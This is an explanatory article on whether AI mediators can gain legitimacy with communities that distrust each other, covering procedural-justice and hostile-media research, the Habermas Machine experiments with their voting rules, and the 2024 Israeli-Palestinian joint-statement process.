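# Legitimacy of AI mediation between communities that distrust each other

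## What a mediator does and what makes people accept one

AI mediation uses artificial intelligence to help people in conflict understand one another or reach agreement. The tools are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write and answer in ordinary language. Researchers have used them to draft joint statements for divided groups, steer conversations between political opponents, and argue people out of false or hostile beliefs. When communities distrust each other, both sides have to accept the AI as a mediator, however well it drafts, and each side has reason to wonder who controls it. Psychologists were studying why people accept or reject human third parties decades before language models existed, and much of what they learned applies to any third party that claims to be fair.

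### Mediation, arbitration and deliberation

A mediator is a third party who helps opponents reach an agreement but has no power to impose one. In binding arbitration, by contrast, the arbitrator hears each party's case and issues a ruling that holds even if the loser strongly objects. A mediator who loses one side's confidence usually can't continue, because that side can leave.

In caucus mediation, the mediator hears each party in private and then proposes a text to all of them. The mediator typically asks each party what it needs and what it could not accept, writes a draft, and repeatedly takes it back to each party for criticism and revises it, until further changes would lose as much support on one side as they gain on the other. At Camp David in September 1978, President Jimmy Carter's team worked largely this way between Egypt and Israel, and went through about 23 drafts in 13 days.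 Private sessions let people admit flexibility that they would hide from an opponent. However, neither side knows what the mediator told the other, so each has to trust that the draft reflects what the parties said.

Deliberation is a discussion, typically in a setting such as a citizens' assembly, in which people give one another reasons and stay open to revising their views before they decide something together. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas built a theory of democratic legitimacy on that exchange of reasons. Mediation aims for terms that the parties can accept. Neighbours who settle a boundary dispute need not change their minds about who was right; they only need terms that both prefer to a lawsuit. A language model that collects a group's opinions and writes a statement for it combines elements of both practices, which is one reason people disagree about the standard it should meet.

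### What "acceptance" can mean

Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a mediator or procedure is entitled to its role and treats them fairly. Normative legitimacy is whether the mediator or procedure deserves acceptance, whatever people believe about it. People may trust a mediator who is secretly paid by one party, or distrust a scrupulous one. Experiments and surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but judging normative legitimacy requires an argument about what a mediator owes the parties. Even impartiality is a disputed requirement, since some theorists hold that a biased mediator can be more credible.

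"Acceptance" also has several meanings. Sometimes it means that people are willing to take part, which includes turning up, answering the questions and staying to the end. Sometimes it means that they judge the mediator fair, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale afterwards. Sometimes it means that they change their minds about the issue or about the people on the other side. To show this, researchers have to measure beliefs before and after the mediation, and ideally compare the results with those of a group that had no mediator.

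Taking part in mediation, considering the mediator fair, changing one's mind and agreeing to a compromise can each happen without the others. An employee may attend a session because the boss insists, while believing that the mediator serves the boss. Someone may rate a mediator as very fair without changing any opinions. A reader may change position after reading a good argument from a source they consider biased. People may also agree to a compromise without changing their beliefs, because they will accept terms they dislike when the alternative is worse.

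People who run peace dialogues know that participants can take part without changing their minds. In *Relational Barriers*, Bland and Ross (2008) draw on their work with community leaders, activists and former prisoners in Northern Ireland and in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They describe participants who are eager to meet the other side because they expect it to become reasonable once it hears the real situation. Neither side expects to learn anything itself. Such a dialogue could have an excellent sign-up rate and still leave everyone disillusioned.

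### Having a say

Researchers in procedural justice study how people judge the process behind a decision, apart from whether they like the decision itself. Their best-known finding is that people accept unwelcome outcomes more readily when they had a voice, meaning a chance to present their side to the decision-maker.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s with mock disputes. Participants who controlled how their case was presented tended to judge the procedure fairer than those whose case an official investigated for them, and this was also true among participants who lost. One explanation is that people like having a voice because it might win them a better result.

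Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested that explanation in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set students a production goal for a task. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, others could do so only after it had been announced and they could no longer change it, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still judged it fairer than those who never spoke. Influence over the result therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People also seem to take being heard as a sign of respect.

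Outside the laboratory, Tom Tyler, in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Among people who had dealt with these authorities in between, the fairness of their treatment did more to explain their later view of the authorities' legitimacy than whether they got what they wanted. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment, since people who already respected the police may have been readier to describe an encounter as fair. Police and courts, unlike mediators, can also compel people. Still, the survey and the experiments agree despite their very different settings.

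The students who spoke too late also show that a procedure can raise its fairness ratings by collecting opinions and ignoring them. A language model can take in long submissions from thousands of people at little cost, so a designer can now let far more people give their views than any human mediator could. Fairness ratings will not show whether those submissions affect the final text.

### Why both sides see bias

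People can get a fair hearing and still see the resulting text as unfair. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) showed how sharply opposing groups can disagree about whether the same material is balanced. The study used news coverage of the September 1982 massacre in Beirut, where Lebanese Christian militiamen killed civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps shortly after Israeli troops had moved into the west of the city. The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Of these, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab, and 49 as mixed or neutral. All watched the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total and in order of broadcast, usually in small groups of mixed opinion.

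Afterwards the students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strong bias against Israel) to 9 (strong bias in Israel's favour), with 5 meaning fair. Pro-Israeli students gave it 2.9 on average and pro-Arab students 6.7, so each camp thought the coverage favoured the other. Each camp also believed the editors personally held views opposed to its own.

Psychologists often express a gap like this as an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If one group rates a mediator's fairness at 4.6 out of 7, another rates it at 4.3, and the spread is 1.5 points, then *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2, which by convention is small. A person picked at random from the first group would then give a higher rating than a person picked at random from the second about 56 per cent of the time, compared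 with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. A *d* of 0.5 is medium and raises the figure to about 64 per cent. The statistics in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* imply a spread of about 1.7 points, so the gap of 3.8 points gives a *d* of roughly 2.3, which is very large. That study compared camps selected for their opposed views, so experiments that try to change people's opinions should be expected to produce much smaller effects.

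Two differences between the camps seem to have driven the result. The first was in their standards. Someone convinced that the facts overwhelmingly favour one side will expect an honest report to be lopsided, and so will find an evenly balanced one unfair. The second was in what they thought the coverage contained. Pro-Arab students estimated that 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students estimated 16 and 57 per cent. When Vallone and colleagues adjusted for perceived content, the camps still disagreed strongly about bias, so both differences contributed.

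Partisans also feared the coverage's effect on neutral viewers. Pro-Israeli students thought that it would turn 68 per cent of them more negative towards Israel, and pro-Arab students put that share at 37 per cent. Mediators deal mostly with partisans who know the conflict well, and within each camp the students who rated themselves better informed saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they could think of more things that the programmes had left out.

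The neutral students' ratings give some reason not to assume that a report is fair because it angers both sides. Their average was 3.8, closer to the pro-Israeli rating than to the pro-Arab one, although the better-informed neutral students came out midway between the two. The researchers had no independent measure of the coverage's fairness, and they declined to say who was right. Both sides may accuse a text of bias whether it is balanced or somewhat tilted.

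The effect also does not appear everywhere. Three days before the 1980 American presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66 per cent said that the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw favouritism, 89 per cent said it worked against their own candidate. After the election the researchers showed supporters of Carter and Ronald Reagan particular newspaper and magazine articles, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these people felt strongly about either man, and the contest was over. The effect seems to require strong commitment to a live issue. An experiment on AI mediation that recruits mildly interested members of the public may therefore find much more trust in the system than activists would show.

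News coverage resembles mediation only loosely, since a broadcaster proposes no terms and the viewers in Stanford had no voice in what they saw. Vallone and colleagues nonetheless expected even the most impartial mediators to be accused of bias and hostile intent, as referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators are. Bland and Ross explain more generally that people assume they see a conflict as it is, so they expect an objective third party to agree with them and attribute its disagreement to hostility.

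### Proposals from the wrong side

People can be biased about a proposal's author as easily as about its text. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses how people tend to think less of a compromise once someone has offered it, most of all when an adversary offers it. In an early test during the Cold War, Ross, Constance Stillinger and their co-workers asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic nuclear arms cuts by both superpowers. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought it favoured the United States or treated both countries evenly. When they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, 44 per cent thought so.

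Of the people told that the plan came from unnamed policy analysts, 80 per cent considered it favourable or even-handed. That was ten points lower than among those told it came from their own president, while the share among those told it came from the adversary was 46 points lower. A mediator who can present a proposal under a neutral name may therefore win acceptance for terms that would fail if either party offered them to the other.

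In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed Israeli Jews a peace plan that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. Both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs also rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed that it came from the other side. Lee Ross, one of the researchers, said in an address reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible* that Israelis preferred a Palestinian proposal labelled as Israeli to an Israeli proposal labelled as Palestinian.

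People can also distrust a proposal because it comes from political opponents within their own nation. Maoz and colleagues also attributed a proposal to Israel's own government, which was then dovish, or inclined to compromise. Jewish hawks, but not doves, saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary. Arab respondents likewise saw it as bad for their own people. Even if both national leaderships trust a mediator, hardliners on each side may see it as a tool of their opponents, and hardliners can wreck an agreement.

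A name may change the value of unchanged terms partly because people read the terms differently. A promise to withdraw "in stages" can sound prudent from a friend but like a stalling tactic from an enemy, and Maoz and colleagues examined such differences in their third study. People may also infer that terms their opponent is willing to accept must be good for the opponent and so bad for their own side. That would explain the result of an experiment described in *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had proposed. They rated the concession higher when they read that the Palestinians had rejected it than when they read that the Palestinians had accepted it. Some human mediators guard against this by asking the parties to answer a draft in confidence and announcing the answers only if everyone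 has said yes.

Being heard appears to soften the reaction. In another experiment that Ross described in the same address, negotiators listened to their counterpart's arguments and then made an offer. Some said it was the proposal they had brought with them, while others said they had changed their original proposal after listening. The terms were identical, but pairs in which one negotiator claimed to have changed the proposal were much more likely to agree. That claim was false. It increased perceived legitimacy, but most people would think the deception illegitimate if they discovered it, and it would probably then stop working.

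A third party avoids the distrust directed at an adversary only while people see the two as separate. Bland and Ross observe that the weaker party to a conflict often responds coolly when a powerful outsider proposes an exchange of concessions, even if the terms would improve on the present situation, because the process itself feels humiliating. If a community comes to see a mediator as its opponent's tool, the mediator's proposals may be received no better than Gorbachev's.

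### How a developer shapes a language model

When the mediator is a language model, people can direct such suspicion at the company or institute that built the model and made choices that affect what it writes.

The developer first gathers a very large body of text and trains the model to predict each word from the words before it. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of internal numbers, and the model picks up grammar, facts, styles of argument and habits of description. If one community in a conflict publishes far more than the other, or publishes in a language that the developer collected more of, the model is likely to use that community's names for places and events by default, even if no one intends it.

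Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of material. They write or choose examples of good answers. They also have people or other models pick the better of two answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Whoever writes the guidelines for these comparisons has considerable influence over how the model handles disputed questions, including whether it takes a position, which claims it treats as settled, and how sharply it criticises a government.

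The last way to influence the model is through its standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which it receives before each conversation and which users normally do not see. These might tell the model to give each side equal space, use one name for a disputed city, or avoid a topic altogether. Changing them takes minutes and requires no retraining. The organisation that deploys the model often writes them, rather than the developer, so a peacebuilding group and a political party could run the same model with opposite instructions. Someone who asks only which company built a mediator may therefore not find out who wrote its instructions.

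## The Habermas Machine: group statements written by a language model

The best-known attempt to automate caucus mediation is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to write group statements, texts that members of a divided group can jointly endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Most participants were strangers who had signed up on a crowdsourcing website. They disagreed about public policy, but the researchers did not select them for belonging to hostile groups, so the experiments are better evidence of how the procedure works than of how hostile groups would receive it.

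### The 2022 model

The Habermas Machine grew out of an earlier DeepMind system, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). The researchers put 3,211 people in the UK into small groups and asked them to write opinions on questions such as whether to renationalise the railways. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, drafted consensus statements from those opinions, and participants rated how far they agreed with each draft on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from a person's written opinion how much that person will agree with a new statement.

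For each question the finished system wrote 16 candidates and used the reward model's predictions to pick the best one for the group. "Best for the group" can mean different things. Suppose that five people's predicted agreement is 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2 for one statement, and 5 each for another. A utilitarian rule picks the first statement because its average is higher, 6 against 5. A Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, considers only the least satisfied person and picks the second. Both rules belong to one family of formulas:

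W = [average of u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is each person's predicted agreement, and α sets how heavily the formula penalises inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the average score, and as α approaches infinity, it gives the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues compared the rules on real groups and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one.

Participants preferred the system's best statement to the best opinion by another group member 65 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, since members had written to state their own views rather than to find agreement. In a more useful test of whether the system took members' opinions into account, the researchers left one or two members' opinions out of some statements without telling them. On the seven-point scale, excluded members agreed with the result 0.47 points less than included members did, but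 they rated its quality about the same. Members' opinions therefore did affect the outcome, unlike those of the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment, who spoke too late to change it.

Bakker and colleagues also warned that someone could present such a statement as unanimous when it was not, or use it to justify a decision the group had never backed.

### From private opinions to a final vote

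In the 2024 experiments, each group of about five people discussed three questions in an hour. At the start and end of the session, participants rated their position on each question, such as whether the voting age should be lowered to 16.

For each question, every member spent five minutes privately writing an opinion, with an average length of 65 words. A version of Chinchilla, fine-tuned on well-rated statements from earlier groups, then generated 16 candidate statements from all the opinions. A smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, used each member's opinion to predict how much that member would agree with each candidate.

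The researchers had trained the reward model on earlier participants' rankings of statements, which they split into pairs. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability that a person prefers one statement to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first statement's score minus the second's. The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if the first statement scores one point higher.

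The system turned the scores into a predicted ranking for each member, counted the rankings as ballots in a simulated election, and kept the winning statement. It repeated this process to produce several winning statements, which the members then rated and ranked. An election using the members' own rankings chose the initial group statement.

Each member then wrote a private critique of that statement. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the initial statement to produce revised statements in the same way. The members ranked these too, then chose between the initial winner and the revised winner. A full round on one question took about 15 minutes.

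Like the Habermas Machine, Carter's team at Camp David took drafts back to each side for criticism, but they did it many more times, while the machine allowed only one revision. Members of the machine's groups never spoke to one another. The machine also asked them no follow-up questions, so it had no information about what a member would accept unless that member wrote it down.

Most of the selection takes place before anyone votes, because members see only the statements that won the simulated elections. If the reward model wrongly predicts a member's preferences, the system may discard the draft that person would have liked best. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. In a conflict between two language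 communities, most of those people could be on one side.

### Counting the ballots

The 2022 system averaged predicted scores, which assumes that a score of 6 means the same thing for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that averaging may also reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. The Habermas Machine instead gives each member one ranking of equal weight and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the candidates two at a time.

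Suppose five people are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the model has written three statements. Statement A would keep the age at 18 and teach more politics in schools. Statement B would lower it to 16 for local elections only. Statement C is B with a few words changed for the worse.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | B | C |
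| Bilal | A | B | C |
| Carol | A | B | C |
| David | B | C | A |
| Esther | B | C | A |

Three of the five prefer A to B, and the same three prefer A to C. All five prefer B to C. Since A beats each rival head to head, it wins under the Schulze method.

A simpler rule might give two points for a first choice and one for a second. B would then win with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. Without C, A would beat B by three votes to two under either rule. Under the points rule, then, adding C would change the winner, even though C is a near-copy that nobody ranked first.

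The Schulze method avoids this because it has a property called independence of clones, meaning that adding a copy of a candidate cannot change whether the original or its rivals win. This matters more for a language model than for a human drafter, because a model that writes 16 candidates is likely to write many that resemble one another. Without this property, the outcome could depend on how often the model repeated itself.

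Head-to-head contests sometimes go in a circle. Suppose that, among nine people, A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest victory. The chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5. A's direct win over B has a strength of 7, while the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 5. A wins because it has the stronger chain against both B and C.

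Tessler, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. The system's success therefore came more from predicting what each person would accept than from the model's drafting.

### The contest with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six (439 participants) and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. They trained these mediators to write group statements and promised a bonus for each one that the group preferred. In every round, the other members read one statement by the human mediator and one by the model. They preferred the model's statement 56 per cent of the time. They also endorsed the model's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality.

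The model wrote longer statements, 126 words on average against 105, and length affected all the ratings. But the model's statements still received higher endorsement ratings after the researchers adjusted for length.

This is a modest win over mediators who were ordinary members of the public with a little training. They took several minutes on a task that the model finished in seconds. Neither the mediators' statements nor the model's went through a round of critiques in this experiment, so the groups were comparing first drafts. Professional mediators rely heavily on revision, and the experiment did not test how well the amateurs would have done with a second attempt.

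Critiques did improve the model's own statements. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might simply have valued a text more after working on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements from a system that had been given the critiques and from one that had not. The groups ranked the first system's statements higher, which shows that people's contributions affected the result, as with the excluded opinions in 2022.

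### Whether groups moved closer together

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split three to two scores 20, a group split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group, in which everyone is on the same side, however weakly, scores 100. After sessions with the Habermas Machine, this score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

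Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement, and their division score did not change. Tessler and colleagues conclude that mediation reduced disagreement more than exposure to other views did. The comparison is not exact, because the mediated groups also had a critique stage, which gave them extra time to think about the issue. The 372 people also did not talk to one another, so the experiment leaves open whether the model would reduce division more than an ordinary conversation.

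Groups also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the model's. The analysis was exploratory, and members in those rounds had also read the model's statement, but the result suggests that a good group statement moves people toward agreement whoever writes it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation rather than anything special about the AI.

People can accept a group statement without changing their minds. When asked after each round whether their view had moved, participants reported no change 60 per cent of the time and a move towards the group's opinion 30 per cent of the time. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Many seem to have found a statement that fitted the view they already held.

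### How much the minority counted

A system designed to win endorsement could succeed by pleasing the majority and ignoring everyone else. To test for this, the researchers converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed it on a line running from a clear "no" to a clear "yes" on the question. They estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions. If the majority's opinions average 1 on the line and the minority's average 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

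In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. It had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised statements. The researchers think the first draft leaned towards the majority, the minority objected, and the revision moved towards the minority.

In groups with some initial disagreement, opinion shifted towards the majority in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and towards the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that groups moved towards the majority simply because more of the statements leaned that way.

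These weights are a limited measure of fairness. A text's position on the line correlates only moderately with the rating its writer gave (r = 0.64), and a statement could have the right position but explain the minority's reasons poorly. Proportional weight is also a contestable standard, because in a dispute between two peoples, the smaller one may insist that a settlement treat them as equals, whatever their numbers.

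The weights are averages too, so they guarantee nothing to any particular minority. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, it wins. This can happen because the Schulze method is independent of clones, so the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

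They propose giving minorities a veto in proportion to their size. Voters who make up a share s of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − s of the available statements to it. In the voting-age example, David and Esther are two-fifths of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than three-fifths of the statements to it. They both prefer B and C, two of the three statements, to A, so they can block A. Everyone prefers B to C, so the whole group can block C. This leaves only B, although A won under the Schulze method.

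However, this result depends on C, the near-copy. Without C, David and Esther would prefer only half of the options to A and could no longer block A, while the three others could block B. The veto therefore protects a minority only if the model writes a fair spread of statements, and whoever trains the model affects that spread. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find the spread broadly acceptable. They tested their method on preferences that a language model generated for imaginary people, and found that the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have vetoed.

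In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) argue that if fairness enters only when people vote on finished statements, the model that drafts those statements still controls the agenda, because it decides what people can vote on. Their method instead builds the statement a piece at a time, searching at each step for the wording that will leave the least satisfied member best off. In simulations, this produced statements that suited the worst-off member better than the Habermas Machine's did, but the members were language models standing in for people.

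### An online citizens' assembly

To test the system on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. It found 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts and set aside no time for learning about the issues.

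The participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had, and their division fell by a similar amount. On some questions, separate groups shifted in the same direction. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Support for encouraging national pride also rose, from 42 to 57 per cent, so the shifts did not all favour one political side.

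When many separate groups move the same way, the model may have nudged them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards "yes" when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covered only nine questions and one kind of bias. It would not detect a model that placed its statements in the middle while consistently giving one side the better arguments.

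Views on Brexit did not change. Of the nine questions, this was probably the one on which people most identified with a side, so it is the most relevant to communities that distrust each other. One question in one assembly is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to expect the average shift of 8 points in a conflict where people have taken sides for decades.

### Whether people judged the system fair

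Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that judges who had not taken part in the discussions rated the model's statements higher for "perceived fairness" than the human ones. The detailed results are weaker. The 155 judges found the model's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but there was no statistically significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view, or were polarising.

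The judges did think the human statements were more likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. This may be what the summary means by fairness, and it is relevant because people want a mediator that does not push its own position. Yet a text can be free of its writer's opinions and still misrepresent one side. The judges also had no part in the disagreement, and the Stanford study of news coverage showed that neutral outsiders' ratings can be a poor guide to how the people affected will feel.

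The group members rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and how well it was argued. Neither rating measures whether they thought the mediator had treated them fairly.

The stronger version of the claim has spread anyway. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI tools for public deliberation, repeats that the model's statements scored higher for fairness. It also describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, although only the 200 in the online assembly were representative.

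Other features of the experiments limit what they can show about legitimacy. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had generated the group statements, so people endorsed the texts knowing that a machine was involved. But no comparison group believed that a person had written the same texts, so the results cannot show whether this knowledge raised or lowered participants' opinion of them. The researchers also did not vary what people heard about the developer. Someone who would accept a statement from an unnamed algorithm might object on learning that Google or the other side's government built it.

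Participants had also agreed to take part for pay, so the results are weak evidence about who would refuse. Later surveys of attitudes to AI-run deliberation address that question directly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people may object in principle to letting a computer generate political ideas.

The choice of questions probably helped as well. The researchers had a language model generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples, then removed those that seemed unsafe, unclear or likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but communities in conflict often most need to discuss the questions that such a filter removes. About 23 per cent of the rounds in the main experiments began with no disagreement.

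Participants also took on no obligations by endorsing a statement. They could endorse a sentence about the minimum wage without losing anything, but a community that endorses one about a border may lose land. Opponents who would have to live under an agreement have reason to check it for hidden disadvantages, and reactive devaluation would add to their suspicion.

### Later tests

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model wins agreement by being vague. It reanalysed Habermas Machine statements on eight topics, from groups whose members had started on opposite sides. The researchers defined a statement as ambiguous if people would disagree about what it allowed in particular cases, and used language models to simulate those people. As ambiguity increased, fewer participants strongly agreed with a statement and more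 were neutral or agreed slightly, while the share who disagreed changed little. Vague wording seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents. The finding is correlational, and the researchers checked their simulated judgments against real people's on only one topic, where the two matched moderately (a correlation of 0.48).

Other systems may not treat minorities as favourably as the Habermas Machine did. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers had 18 language models summarise up to 1,000 Americans' opinions on a question. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A separate model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. People who saw themselves as in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about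 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. These gaps are small, but they appeared across all the models. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the models wrote their summaries without a simulated election or critiques, and they worked from hundreds of opinions rather than five. Any of these differences might explain why the Habermas Machine treated minorities better.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents also replace the participants. An agent interviews a user, remembers what it learned, and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf. The agents write and rank statements, and the Schulze method determines the winner. By the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649).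 In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The gap in similarity suggests that the model's habits partly replace people's views when they do not speak for themselves, though its size is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic. Users can correct what their agent has written, and the site emails them each week reminding them to check.

Much of the remaining debate is about whether consensus is the right goal, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the main philosophical objections.

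The more recent *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) studied live disputes rather than written opinions. Researchers assigned people playing a seller in conflict with a buyer to have no mediator, a human mediator or an AI mediator. The AI mediator used a small OpenAI model to follow the conversation and decide when to step in, and a larger one to write the messages. The human mediators could also interject during the dispute, which gave them more of a mediator's usual role than in the DeepMind experiment. They were again crowdsourced workers, so this comparison also leaves out experienced professionals.

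## Joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, 2024

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers with little at stake. Researchers and peace activists have also tried similar tools with people from two societies at war. *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders agreed on ten joint statements between April and July 2024, while Israel was fighting in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

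The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of more than 160 civil society organisations, convened the process. The company Remesh, whose platform the United Nations had already used for consultations in Yemen and Libya, supplied the software, and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series drafted the statements. Konya and colleagues wanted to help a peace effort rather than run an experiment, so they had no comparison group. Their lead author works for Remesh and another works for ALLMEP, so most of the evidence comes from people with reason to want the process to succeed.

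### Separate rounds first

ALLMEP recruited participants through its member organisations, and its leaders approached the heads of some organisations personally. The organisers divided the participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel. They gave Palestinian citizens of Israel a separate group because some of them do not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians, and a two-sided process might have marginalised them.

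Each group first held its own dialogue, in Hebrew or Palestinian Arabic. At least 70 people took part in the Israeli Jewish round, 28 in the round for Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and 13 in the round for Palestinian citizens of Israel. About 138 then took part in a joint round. Participants were anonymous, so nobody knows exactly how many different people took part.

Whichever group went first would have to do so without any sign of good faith from the others. Because Israeli Jews were on the more powerful side, the organisers asked them to go first.

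The separate rounds covered values, hopes for the future and "red lines", meaning words or actions that might make further dialogue impossible. Participants listed the red lines they would not cross and those they would not accept the other side crossing. The organisers then looked for matches and shared them with all the groups. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had themselves ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians.

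Palestinians also objected to support for the war and to the belief that the Israeli army is moral, but these objections matched Israeli red lines less closely. The nearest Israeli red line was against harming Palestinian civilians, and a person could sincerely oppose harming civilians while still supporting the army.

One Israeli red line ruled out justifying the attack of 7 October. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed it, some feared that it would also stop people from discussing why the attack had happened. The facilitators agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line, but explaining its causes would not. They worked this out by talking to one another, without the model. The distinction gave participants a way to raise a subject that might otherwise have ended the joint dialogue.

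### Drafting and voting

The joint round opened with a video call. Participants then answered open-ended questions on Remesh and voted on one another's answers. Each person voted on only a sample of the answers, and an algorithm predicted the rest of their votes. The dialogue stayed open for a few days so that people who missed the live session could contribute.

The organisers next selected the answers that seemed most likely to have support in every group. Many of these repeated the same idea or combined several. The language model listed the distinct ideas, then wrote a short statement for each one in English, Arabic and Hebrew, following the participants' wording where it could. Native speakers compared the drafts with the original answers and corrected them. A panel with members from all sides had to agree that the wording was fair before the statements went to a vote. Konya and colleagues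 say that the model shortened this stage to a few hours, when it can take months if the parties negotiate every text themselves.

In the final vote, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale and ranked the statements by preference. The organisers counted these votes without using AI predictions. Only the reviewers could revise the text. Participants could vote a statement down but, unlike users of the Habermas Machine, could not send back criticisms and receive a new draft.

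### How bridging-based ranking works

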